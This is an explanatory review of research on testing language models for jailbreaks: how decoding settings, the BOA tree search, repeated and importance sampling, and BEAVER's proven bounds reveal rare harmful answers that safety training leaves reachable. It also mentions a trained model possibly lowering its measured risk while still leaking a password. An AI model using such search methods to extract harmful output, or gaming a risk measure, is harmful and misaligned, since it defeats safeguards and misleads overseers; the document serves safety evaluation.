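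Many services let callers choose decoding settings. In Modular's serving software, for example, the user's values override the model's configuration file, which overrides the software's defaults. A test of the default settings covers only callers who change nothing. To cover the rest, the tester has to consider every text permitted under at least one allowed setting, and look for the combination of settings that makes harmful answers most probable. Truncation sometimes discards mostly safe texts, so the least restrictive combination may not be the one that does this. If callers can turn truncation off, every finite text is permitted and only the probabilities are informative. Limits on temperature then matter a great deal. On the token tree, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 would let a caller increase the probability of harmful output from 0.059 to 0.231.

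With open weights, the user controls decoding completely. A tester can still fix a decoding policy to compare models, but an Unsat result under p = 0.9 offers no protection against a user who removes that limit.

Published studies use different decoding settings. Lin and colleagues, who criticize greedy-only tests, mainly use vendor defaults, while other work uses the model's untruncated probabilities at temperature 1. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, uses a temperature of 0.7 and argues that no single value can be a universal standard. It notes that an early MLCommons safety benchmark used 0.01 to reduce variation, and that the benchmark's developers acknowledged that a higher temperature might produce more unsafe answers.

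Models respond differently to decoding settings, so no fixed correction can convert results from one setting to another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that the higher one always increased the average harmfulness of Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. Using each vendor's default settings makes models hard to compare even within one study. Lin and colleagues found jailbreaks for 34.38% of prompts with Gemma 3 4B and 24.22% with Llama 3.1 8B. However, they ran Gemma at temperature 1.0 with p = 0.95 and k = 64, and Llama at 0.6 with p = 0.9, so the settings may explain as much of the ten-point difference as the weights do.

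## Searching for one harmful text, and what each answer proves

Listing every permitted text and running the judge on each is too slow to solve the jailbreak oracle problem, even for short answers. Under top-k with k = 10, a 20-token answer has 10²⁰ possible versions, and a machine that checked a million of them per second would need about three million years. Two choices at each of 40 steps still give about 10¹² texts. In the slides for their conference talk, Lin and colleagues put the search space on the order of k²⁰⁰ for 200-token answers.

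Sampling avoids the list but keeps returning the most probable texts. A text with probability q turns up about once in 1/q runs, so a tester who draws 1,000 answers has a 99.9% chance of missing a text with a one-in-a-million probability. Lin and colleagues therefore built BOA, a program that searches the less probable parts of the tree.

### How BOA works

In the revised version, BOA first draws ten answers by ordinary sampling and judges them, which is enough when harmful answers are common. If none is harmful, it starts a priority search. It keeps a queue of unfinished texts, takes the one with the best score, extends it by a token and scores the results. The score estimates, from a few trial continuations, how likely an unfinished text is to lead to a harmful one. BOA drops any unfinished text whose probability falls below the likelihood threshold.

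If the queue empties before the search finds a qualifying harmful text, the answer is Unsat. The search uses the score only to choose the next branch, and uses the threshold to exclude branches.

The token tree from the first section shows all three outcomes. With ε = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.0425 after one token and 0.041 after two. The search drops W (0.03) at the first step and keeps R and S. At the second step, only the safe refusal is probable enough, so the queue empties and the search returns Unsat. With ε = 0.01, all three first tokens pass, and the search can return the harmful "Sure" text or the refusal that turns harmful, whichever it reaches first. If time runs out after it has checked only the safe refusal, it returns Timeout, although two qualifying harmful texts exist.

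To save time, BOA screens out obvious refusals with a quick check before it calls the slower judge, processes texts in batches and reuses earlier verdicts. Lin and colleagues report that these measures and the 512-token shortcut raised the average number of texts judged per prompt from about 990 to about 9,700.

### What the search found

The main experiment used eight open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the newest from 2025. Each ran with its default decoding settings, except Qwen 2.5, which used settings close to those of Qwen 3. The 128 prompts came from JailbreakBench and from the chemical and biological category of HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. BOA ran for up to ten minutes per prompt on Nvidia H100 processors, with ε = 10⁻⁴.

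The discovery rate is the share of prompts for which a method finds a harmful answer. Lin and colleagues compared BOA with plain repeated sampling and with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable unfinished texts at each step. They let each of the other two methods process as many tokens as BOA.

| Model | Sampling | Beam search | BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
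| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |

BOA's advantage over sampling is large for Llama 3.1 8B (31 prompts against 15) and Qwen 3 (27 against 18). For the other six models it is three to five prompts. The 79.8% improvement the paper lists for Llama 2 is nine prompts instead of five. A second round of sampling could easily shift a count by that much, so the size of the gain for any one of these six models is uncertain. But BOA had the higher count for all eight models, which would be unlikely if the search added nothing.

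Sampling alone found 41 of Gemma's 44 and 117 of Vicuna's 122, so a tester of such models gains little from a tree search. Beam search did worse than sampling for five of the eight models. This fits Lin and colleagues' view that safety training concentrates refusals among the most probable texts, which are the ones beam search is designed to find.

Even Vicuna's 95.3% does not show how often a user would receive a harmful answer, because a prompt counts the same whether its harmful answers are common or very rare.

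### One greedy answer against a search

Lin and colleagues also ran BOA on adversarial prompts, which automated attack methods had rewritten to get past a model's safety training. In one set aimed at Llama 3.1, the greedy answer was harmful for 25.0% of prompts, while BOA found a harmful answer for 39.1%. In a set aimed at Qwen 3, made with a different attack method, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%.

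Some of this increase has nothing to do with the attacks, because BOA also finds harmful answers to the plain requests. If the attacked prompts derive from the same 128 requests, which the percentages fit, the main experiment supplies the missing comparison:

| | Plain request, BOA | Attacked prompt, greedy | Attacked prompt, BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 25.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 21.1% | 13.3% | 46.9% |

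For Llama, searching the possible answers to plain requests finds harmful text about as often as attacking the model and reading one greedy answer. When the search is used both with and without the attack, the attack raises the discovery rate by about 15 percentage points for Llama and 26 for Qwen. This supports the conclusion that under attack, more requests have at least one harmful answer that the search can reach. Lin and colleagues go further than the data support when they conclude that adversarial prompts "fundamentally destabilize" a model's safety mechanisms and open many harmful paths. BOA stops at the first harmful answer it finds, so its discovery rate cannot show how many others there are.

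Other researchers have found that greedy tests miss harmful answers. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, report that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models, some newer than those Lin and colleagues tested. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten answers at temperature 2.0. Depending on the model and prompt set, 14.5–38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

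That result is less alarming than it looks, because temperature 2.0 is far above the usual defaults and some of the lost refusals were mistaken: about half of the 2,650 prompts in the full test were ones a model ought to answer. Howard and colleagues also found that when the greedy answer to a prompt was neither a refusal nor harmful, only 0.7–1.4% of the samples were harmful.

For some purposes a greedy answer is good enough. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines whether a score computed from a model's internal activations can predict which jailbreaks succeed. Its main results rest on one greedy answer per prompt, and it checks them against five more answers per prompt sampled at temperature 1, 3,000 in total. On Llama, the chance that the score ranked a successful attack above a failed one was 0.220 with the greedy answers and 0.202 with a majority vote over the five samples. But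 single answers exaggerated how often the three models tested disagreed about a request. The measured rate was 0.64, and chance differences between draws were enough to produce a rate of 0.54.

Larsen likewise found that at temperature 1.0, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B got the same label as the combined verdict of several samples 90.3% of the time. These studies measure what a model usually does or how prompts compare on average. A single answer can be fairly good evidence for that, but it can still be nearly useless for deciding whether any harmful text exists, because one harmful answer among thousands changes the result.

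### Rechecking a Sat

A tester can recheck a Sat answer using its witness, the harmful text that the oracle returns, even if the search that found it was haphazard. For the three largest models, the tester needs the compressed weights that Lin and colleagues used, because the same text may have a different probability under the original weights and fall below the threshold.

The witness may also be incomplete. BOA's trial continuations run for 200 tokens, and the judge evaluates the text generated by then. If the answer has not ended, the recorded probability is that of an opening shared by many longer answers. The formal problem concerns complete responses, but this difference hardly weakens the evidence of harm, since a user who received any of those longer answers would also read the harmful passage.

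The judge is the less reliable part of the test. BOA guides its search with a modified version of the judge that gives the final verdict, and it may submit thousands of texts before one passes, so it tends to find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. Running the same judge again would repeat such a mistake, so a different judge or a human reader is a better check.

### When Unsat would be a proof

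In June 2025, Lin and colleagues called every Unsat answer provisional because it meant only that the search had found nothing in the time and space available. In the revised paper, they call the result inconclusive if time runs out, but say that exhausting all qualifying paths guarantees that no jailbreak exists within the likelihood budget. That guarantee holds only if every qualifying text was either judged or ruled out for a valid reason, and several of BOA's shortcuts make that doubtful.

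A bad score delays a branch but doesn't remove it from the queue. Lin and colleagues say they keep even apparent refusals at a very low priority, because models often refuse at first and then comply. The quick refusal check is riskier, because if it misclassifies a finished harmful answer as a refusal, that answer never reaches the main judge. The search can't correct the error later, since a finished text has no further branches.

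The limit to the 512 most probable tokens matters only where those tokens have a total probability below p. BOA then ignores some permitted tokens, which could have probabilities close to 1/513. That is well above 10⁻⁴, which is always enough for a first token to pass the threshold at ε = 10⁻⁴. Such steps are probably rare for Llama 3.1 8B, which had an average of 2.33 candidates per step. The limit makes no difference for the Gemma and Qwen models, because their policies allow at most 64 or 20 tokens. Recording whether the 512 tokens reached p at every step would show whether BOA had ignored any permitted tokens because of the limit.

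The threshold rule is a bigger problem because BOA also applies it to unfinished texts. BOA can therefore discard a harmful answer at an improbable first token, even if the complete answer would qualify. A safe rule would keep an unfinished text as long as its probability is at least the lowest threshold at any length it could still reach. That would leave many more branches in the queue and turn some Unsat answers into Timeouts. With the current rule, Unsat means at most that no harmful text stays above the threshold at every step.

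A fixed threshold removes the problem. A sequence's probability never rises as the text grows, so a branch that drops below the threshold stays below it. A fixed threshold also limits the size of the search. Different openings of the same length are mutually exclusive results of one run, so their probabilities add up to at most one. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶, at most a million openings of any given length can qualify, or 200 million across all lengths up to 200 tokens. Completing this large but finite search would support the kind of safety bound that Lin and colleagues propose for developers.

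The relative threshold also limits how many texts can qualify, to 1/(ε × Lₙ), but this limit grows with text length because Lₙ shrinks. In the earlier 200-step example, up to 1.7 × 10²¹ texts could qualify at ε = 10⁻⁴. The relative threshold is fairer to long answers, but having so many possible texts makes it much harder to prove that none of them is harmful.

### How much the Timeouts leave open

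Lin and colleagues say that Timeout rates ranged from 41.4% of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B to 69.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Vicuna must lie outside this range, since BOA found a harmful answer for all but 4.7% of its prompts. The published rates give the full split for the two Llama 3.1 models:

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sat | 31 | 17 |
| Unsat | 8 | 58 |
| Timeout | 89 | 53 |

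The experiment does not establish which model has more prompts with a qualifying harmful text. The larger model has a lower discovery rate, at 13.3% against 24.2%, but any prompt that timed out could also have such a text. If the Sat and Unsat answers are correct, the true share of prompts with one is between 24% and 94% for the smaller model and between 13% and 55% for the larger one, and these ranges overlap widely.

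The larger model gets many Unsat answers largely because its refusals are short and have few variants. They average 12 tokens, with about 1.77 candidates per step, so a typical refusal has roughly 950 versions, compared with about 3 × 10⁸ for the smaller model. BOA can search a tree of 950 versions in ten minutes but is very unlikely to finish one of 3 × 10⁸. A model trained to refuse briefly and always in the same words would therefore be easier to check, even if it were no safer.

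A Timeout also depends on the hardware. Faster processors would turn some Timeouts into Sat or Unsat without any change to the model, so discovery rates are comparable only when the searches use the same time limit and machines. Lin and colleagues found that the rates rose with search time for every model.

The result for latent adversarial training, the defence that held up even under top-k, needs the same caution, because its discovery rates of 0% under the default settings and 2.3% with k = 5 count both Timeouts and Unsat answers as failures to find anything. The team's poster labels the first figure "default decoding" and only the second "BOA", which leaves some doubt about whether a full search produced the zero. But the contrast with the undefended Llama 3.1 8B under top-k is too large to be explained by the time limit alone. The result also agrees with the earlier *Latent Adversarial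 Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which tested the defence by attacking the model's input and found improved resistance with few side effects.

### Certification or falsification

In the abstract on the conference website, Lin and colleagues present BOA as a way to achieve "model certification under extreme adversarial conditions". But in their limitations section, they describe it as "a falsification tool rather than a formal verifier of model safety" and say that it provides lower bounds on vulnerability. On their poster, they write that a successful search proves that a jailbreak exists, while a failed one gives "coverage, not safety".

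The second description fits the results much better. To certify a model even for these 128 prompts, a tester would need a sound Unsat for each one. BOA returned Unsat for 8 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 58 with the 70B model, and those answers depend on the shortcuts above. In their talk, Lin and colleagues object that finite sampling cannot establish safety. A tree search that stops after ten minutes cannot establish it either, although it is often better than sampling at finding counterexamples.

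Even if every answer were Unsat, the result would apply only to the prompts tested and to single-turn exchanges, in which the user sends one message and the model replies once. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many real jailbreaks build up over several messages, each of which may look innocent. To search such a conversation, BOA would have to branch over the user's possible messages as well as the model's replies, and no decoding policy limits what the user can say.

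## Estimating the total probability of harmful texts

A provider cannot learn from an oracle how often users will receive harmful text. For that it needs the harmful-output probability, written H(p) for the prompt p:

H(p) = Σ P(r | M, p, D) × J(p, r)

The sum runs over the permitted set, so H(p) is the chance that one run gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call this query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

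### Existence against total probability

On the token tree, H is 0.0594 even though the correct answer to the existence question at ε = 0.05 is Unsat.

The answer can also be Sat when harmful texts are extremely rare. Suppose that, under the earlier policy of 200 independent steps, the judge labels just one text harmful, and that text has ten unlikely tokens. Its probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, well above the threshold of 5.8 × 10⁻²² at ε = 10⁻⁴, so the correct answer is Sat. Yet a service that received this prompt a billion times a day would produce the text about once in 14 million years. Jones and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that optimize for a bad behaviour, since these can find cases too rare to matter in practice.

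After repairing a model, a developer can use the witness from a Sat result as a test case. But if the model can word the same harmful answer in many other ways, training it not to produce that one wording may barely change what users receive.

The total is the better guide to harm in deployment, because the expected number of harmful answers is the number of runs times H. Angell and colleagues give an example with a million queries a day, each with a 10⁻⁶ probability of a harmful output. The model then gives one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one each day. The total is also safer for comparing a model before and after a defence, because moving probability between safe texts leaves H unchanged but can change the oracle's answer at a fixed ε.

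### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate H is to run the model n times on the prompt and divide the number of harmful answers by n. The standard error of this estimate is √(H(1 − H)/n). For the token tree, 1,000 runs give a standard error of 0.0075, so the estimate will usually fall between about 0.045 and 0.074.

Estimating the probability of rare harms takes far more runs, because the standard error as a fraction of H is roughly 1/√(nH). To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 10% of its value, a tester needs about a million runs. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 runs still give a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.00048 to 0.0018.

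A sample with no harmful answers still gives an upper limit on H, the probability of a harmful answer. The chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − H)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. BOA draws ten answers before it starts its search, and if all ten are harmless, the limit is about 26%. With ten thousand harmless answers, the limit is about 0.03%, or 300 harmful answers in a million runs.

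Finite sampling can support an upper limit on the total probability of harmful texts, but it cannot show that none exist. The tester needs only the text of the answers. The limit is statistical, unlike the deterministic bounds in the next section, and it assumes that the judge is right and that users get the same model and settings. The sample does not show how far below the limit the true probability is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the estimate is almost always zero and cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

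### Asking the same thing again

Someone who sends the same prompt n times gets at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − H)ⁿ. For the token tree, this probability is 46% after 10 tries and 95% after 50.

In many published success rates, a prompt counts as broken if any of several tries works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that testers can then raise any jailbreak's rate just by sampling more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8, and manual inspection found at least one success for about 42% of the requests. This figure does not estimate H, as the paper warns. A request with H = 0.01 and one with H = 0.5 would both probably count as broken.

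For a set of prompts, the average H is not enough to predict what share will produce a harmful answer within a given number of tries. If every prompt has H = 0.05, about 99.4% of them will give a harmful answer within 100 tries. If a tenth of the prompts have H = 0.5 and the rest have zero, the average is the same, but the share can never exceed 10%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore fit a distribution to the success probabilities of different requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on a single try but better by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on one try may change with more tries.

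### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing texts from another distribution, called the proposal, and correcting for the difference. Here the proposal is a version of the model in which harmful outputs are commoner. If q(r) is the probability that the proposal gives to text r, the estimate from n draws is

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ J(p, rᵢ) × P(rᵢ)/q(rᵢ)

If the proposal produces a harmful text ten times as often as the model does, that text counts as a tenth of a harmful answer. The estimate's average over many repetitions of the test equals H.

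Here is an invented proposal for the token tree:

| Harmful text | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, then harmful | 0.0184 | 0.092 | 0.2 |
| S, then harmful | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| W, then harmful | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

The proposal produces safe texts in the other 49.8% of draws, and these add nothing to the sum. Suppose 100 draws include 9 of the first harmful text, 36 of the second and 6 of the third. The estimate is (9 × 0.2 + 36 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.1)/100 = 0.060. Its standard error is 0.0065, and plain sampling would need about 1,300 runs to get the same standard error.

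The ideal proposal would produce only harmful texts, in the same relative proportions as the model does. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly H, so one draw would be enough to determine H. Angell and colleagues note that sampling from this ideal proposal is generally intractable, so they look for the closest one they can build.

### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

The proposal must be able to produce every harmful text that the model can produce, a condition known as shared support. If the proposal on the token tree never turns a refusal into a harmful answer, the estimate converges to 0.041 instead of 0.0594, and more draws only make the wrong number look more certain.

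Replacing a zero probability with a tiny one satisfies the condition but hardly helps in practice. If the proposal gives the refusal that turns harmful a probability of 0.0001, that text has a weight of 184. About nine in ten tests of 1,000 draws will not contain it and will give estimates near 0.041. A test that contains it once will give an estimate above 0.2. The average over all tests is correct, but a tester who runs one test will probably get too low a figure and see no sign of the error. Angell and colleagues ensure that their proposals share the model's support, which rules out zero probabilities for texts the model can produce, but not tiny ones.

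Truncation makes the condition harder to meet. If the tester applies top-p to both the model and the proposal, each may discard tokens that the other keeps. The proposal has to keep every token that the model's policy permits, and P has to be the probability after truncation.

One safeguard is to draw some of the texts from the original model and use the combined distribution as q. If a tenth of the draws come from the original, no weight can exceed 10. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) combine samples from several distributions in this way, including the original. They studied how often a very small model, trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. Their method gave much narrower intervals for the rarest cases than 4.2 million ordinary samples did, using about as many generated tokens, although they caution that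 some of those estimates could still change substantially with longer runs. The experiment did not involve harm, and adapting the method to a yes-or-no judge would take extra work because, they say, it needs a smoother measure that correlates with the property of interest when that property is rarely positive.

Work on a related problem suggests caution when estimating the probability of the rarest events. Wu and Hilton fixed the output rule as greedy decoding and estimated how often a random prompt makes a small model's next token a particular word, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling did best among their methods. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest words, importance sampling often finds no prompt that produces the word and returns an estimate of zero. Among the alternatives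 they compared, the best method depended on whether an underestimate or an overestimate would be worse. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

### Ten thousand answers per request

Angell and colleagues first measured how much a tester misses by sampling only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public dataset, and used them without any jailbreak. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five models at temperature 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

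| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models changed with the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tied on greedy answers. With only a few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but with 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

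The 74% is the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once. Even a request with H = 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of being counted. The figure applies to temperature 1.0, and harmful answers may be rarer at Llama's default of 0.6.

Judge errors could inflate the right-hand column, because the judge checked 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests with only harmless answers would appear in that column. Olmo's result suggests that the judge errs less often than this. Even if every Olmo answer flagged as harmful were a mistake, the error rate would be about one in 50,000, which could explain only about 18 points of Llama's 74%. That comparison assumes the judge errs equally often on both models' answers, which may not be true.

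*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found diminishing returns from extra samples and concluded that a moderate number is often enough to reveal most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice. The results for Llama and Qwen show how much a moderate number can miss. A request with H = 0.001 has about a 10% chance of producing any harmful answers in 100 samples, yet at a million runs a day it would produce about 1,000. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how often people will use the model.

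### How well the shortcut worked

Angell and colleagues then found that estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 draws per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their tests, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 plain samples would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

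They also tested two milder faults, sycophancy (flattering the user) and inventing facts, on 20 ordinary questions each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with sycophancy, the rarer fault.

The comparison on harmful requests excludes requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, which is more than 80% of them for Olmo. The evidence for the method therefore comes from harms that plain sampling can also find, and its accuracy on rarer ones is unknown. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by plain sampling. A proposal that missed the main kind of harm could produce an equally small estimate.

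### Sensitivity to wording

Because each estimate needs fewer runs, Angell and colleagues could test many versions of a request. They had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. The rewordings were not meant to get past safety training, but they often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 0.28 with the most harmful rewording.

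Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, so it needs an independent check. Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 requests, and another 100 to each request's highest-estimate rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. These results confirm that wording matters a great deal, but they cannot confirm ratios as large as a million.

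Some of the rewordings also changed the request. In one published example, the original user wants to dispute a credit card charge to trick a shop, while the rewording leaves out the trick and asks how to proceed legally. A model that answers the rewording more readily than the original is not necessarily less safe. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent in meaning, but they don't report how much of the change in probability comes from rewordings that changed the meaning.

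### From tested prompts to untested ones

If wording matters this much, H for a few prompts says little about deployment, where users send millions of others. For n different prompts, each answered once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − H(p₁)) × (1 − H(p₂)) × … × (1 − H(pₙ))

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. It can be high even if H is low for every prompt. They forecast both this risk and the highest H in a large set of prompts by testing a much smaller set.

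Jones and colleagues fit a trend to the ten highest values of H in the test set and extend it to rarer prompts. Suppose that the top 1% of prompts in a test have H of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, for a tenfold increase in rarity. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the top 0.01% will have at least 10^(−2.67), or 0.002, and the top 0.001% at least 0.017. Forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts came within a factor of ten of the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time.

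Most of these experiments did not measure H because repeated sampling took too much compute. Jones and colleagues instead mainly used the probability of one fixed harmful output or of a keyword in it. Like an oracle's witness, a fixed output leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, they did draw 100 to 500 answers per prompt, and the forecasts remained accurate.

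Angell and colleagues propose replacing the fixed outputs with importance sampling. They used the estimates for 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict how often the other 70% would contain a prompt above a given H, and the predictions matched well. But this was an easy test, because rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. Their forecast also uses only the values observed in the test set, so it cannot predict a prompt worse than any in that set.

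Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method of Jones and colleagues on a harder case. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. They identify two causes. The highest values may rise faster than the trend, or deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred.

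No forecaster can correct for the second cause if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst cases follow the trend. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model might lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its answer. To check for this, they examined 8,064 longer answers from each of their 4-billion-parameter models in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 answers and the trained model in none.

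## Proven bounds on the total probability

A sampling estimate of the harmful-output probability H can be wrong by chance, because it depends on which answers the sampler draws. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can remove this risk by adding up the probabilities of individual texts.

The simplest bound is a lower bound on H. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, explore part of the token tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful texts they find. H is at least this sum, however they search, because the unexplored part can only add to it. On the token tree from the first section, finding the harmful "Sure" text proves that H is at least 0.035. The method cannot show that a prompt is safe, because it gives no upper bound on H.

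An upper bound on H requires adding up the probabilities of the safe texts as well. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a program of the same name that computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safe answer, which is 1 − H.

### The trie and its frontier

BEAVER stores the texts it has explored in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same opening share a path. The leaves of this tree form the frontier. Each leaf is a finished text that the judge has labelled safe, a finished text that it has labelled harmful, or an unresolved text, which is unfinished or still unlabelled. The bounds follow from the leaves:

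lower bound = total probability of the safe leaves

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved leaves

The lower bound is calculated as if every unresolved text were harmful, and the upper bound as if every one were safe. The difference between them is the total probability of the unresolved texts.

At each step, BEAVER selects the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf's text is unfinished, BEAVER runs one forward pass of the network to get the next-token probabilities and replaces the leaf with its continuations. Otherwise, the judge labels the text. BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a tolerance that the tester sets.

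With a tolerance of 0.02, the token tree takes seven steps:

| Selected text | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty text | 1 | expand into R, S and W | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.92 | expand | 0 | 1 |
| R, then safe | 0.9016 | label safe | 0.9016 | 1 |
| S | 0.05 | expand | 0.9016 | 1 |
| S, then harmful | 0.035 | label harmful | 0.9016 | 0.965 |
| W | 0.03 | expand | 0.9016 | 0.965 |
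| W, then safe | 0.024 | label safe | 0.9256 | 0.965 |

The three remaining texts have probabilities of 0.0184, 0.015 and 0.006, all below the tolerance, so BEAVER stops. The probability of a safe text lies between 0.9256 and 0.965, and its true value is 0.9406. The gap of 0.0394 between the bounds is the unresolved mass. The probability of harm, H, therefore lies between 0.035 and 0.0744. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 would settle two more texts and reduce the gap to 0.006.

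### Why the bounds hold after every step

Every possible answer ends at a safe leaf, at a harmful leaf, or at or beyond an unresolved leaf. Expanding a leaf divides its probability among its continuations without changing the total, so neither bound moves. When the judge labels a finished text safe, the lower bound rises by that text's probability, and when it labels the text harmful, the upper bound falls by that amount. The interval therefore never widens, and a tester can stop at any time with valid bounds. The proof requires that generation eventually stops, which a maximum length ensures.

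A real vocabulary is too large for BEAVER to store every continuation. In the main experiments, it keeps at most 500 tokens at each expansion, drops the tail beyond 99% of the probability and limits the number of unresolved leaves to 10,000. It adds the probability of everything it drops to the upper bound, as if all the discarded texts were safe. This pruning widens the gap between the bounds but, unlike BOA's 512-token shortcut, cannot make them wrong.

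The proof also assumes the computed probabilities are exact. In practice, numerical noise changed the classification of 3 to 6 prompts out of 300 between two runs with the same settings, so a prompt whose bound is very close to a cut-off needs a safety margin.

### In what sense the selection rule is optimal

Suresh and colleagues prove that no other method of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer forward passes than BEAVER. A text's probability never rises as the text grows, so if an unfinished text is above the tolerance, all its openings are too. A method that leaves any of these texts unexpanded therefore has an unresolved leaf above the tolerance. Every method of this kind must expand all the unfinished texts above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. The token tree has four such texts (the empty text, R, S and W), so four forward passes are necessary and sufficient.

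BEAVER may still not have the narrowest gap after a given number of passes. Suppose that one unfinished text has probability 0.5 and hundreds of continuations, while another has probability 0.3 and can only end. BEAVER expands the first, which leaves the gap unchanged. Expanding the second would have let the judge settle 0.3 of the probability.

In one experiment, Suresh and colleagues also tried a rule that favours branches where harmful texts have already turned up. On the insecure-code task with Qwen3 4B, this rule used 30% more passes than BEAVER's and left 122 of 300 prompts undecided, compared with 143 for BEAVER's. Lowering BEAVER's tolerance tenfold left 99 undecided but took more than five times as many passes. A tester who wants to settle as many prompts as possible may therefore do better with a rule that is not optimal in the sense of the proof.

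### Three tasks and five models

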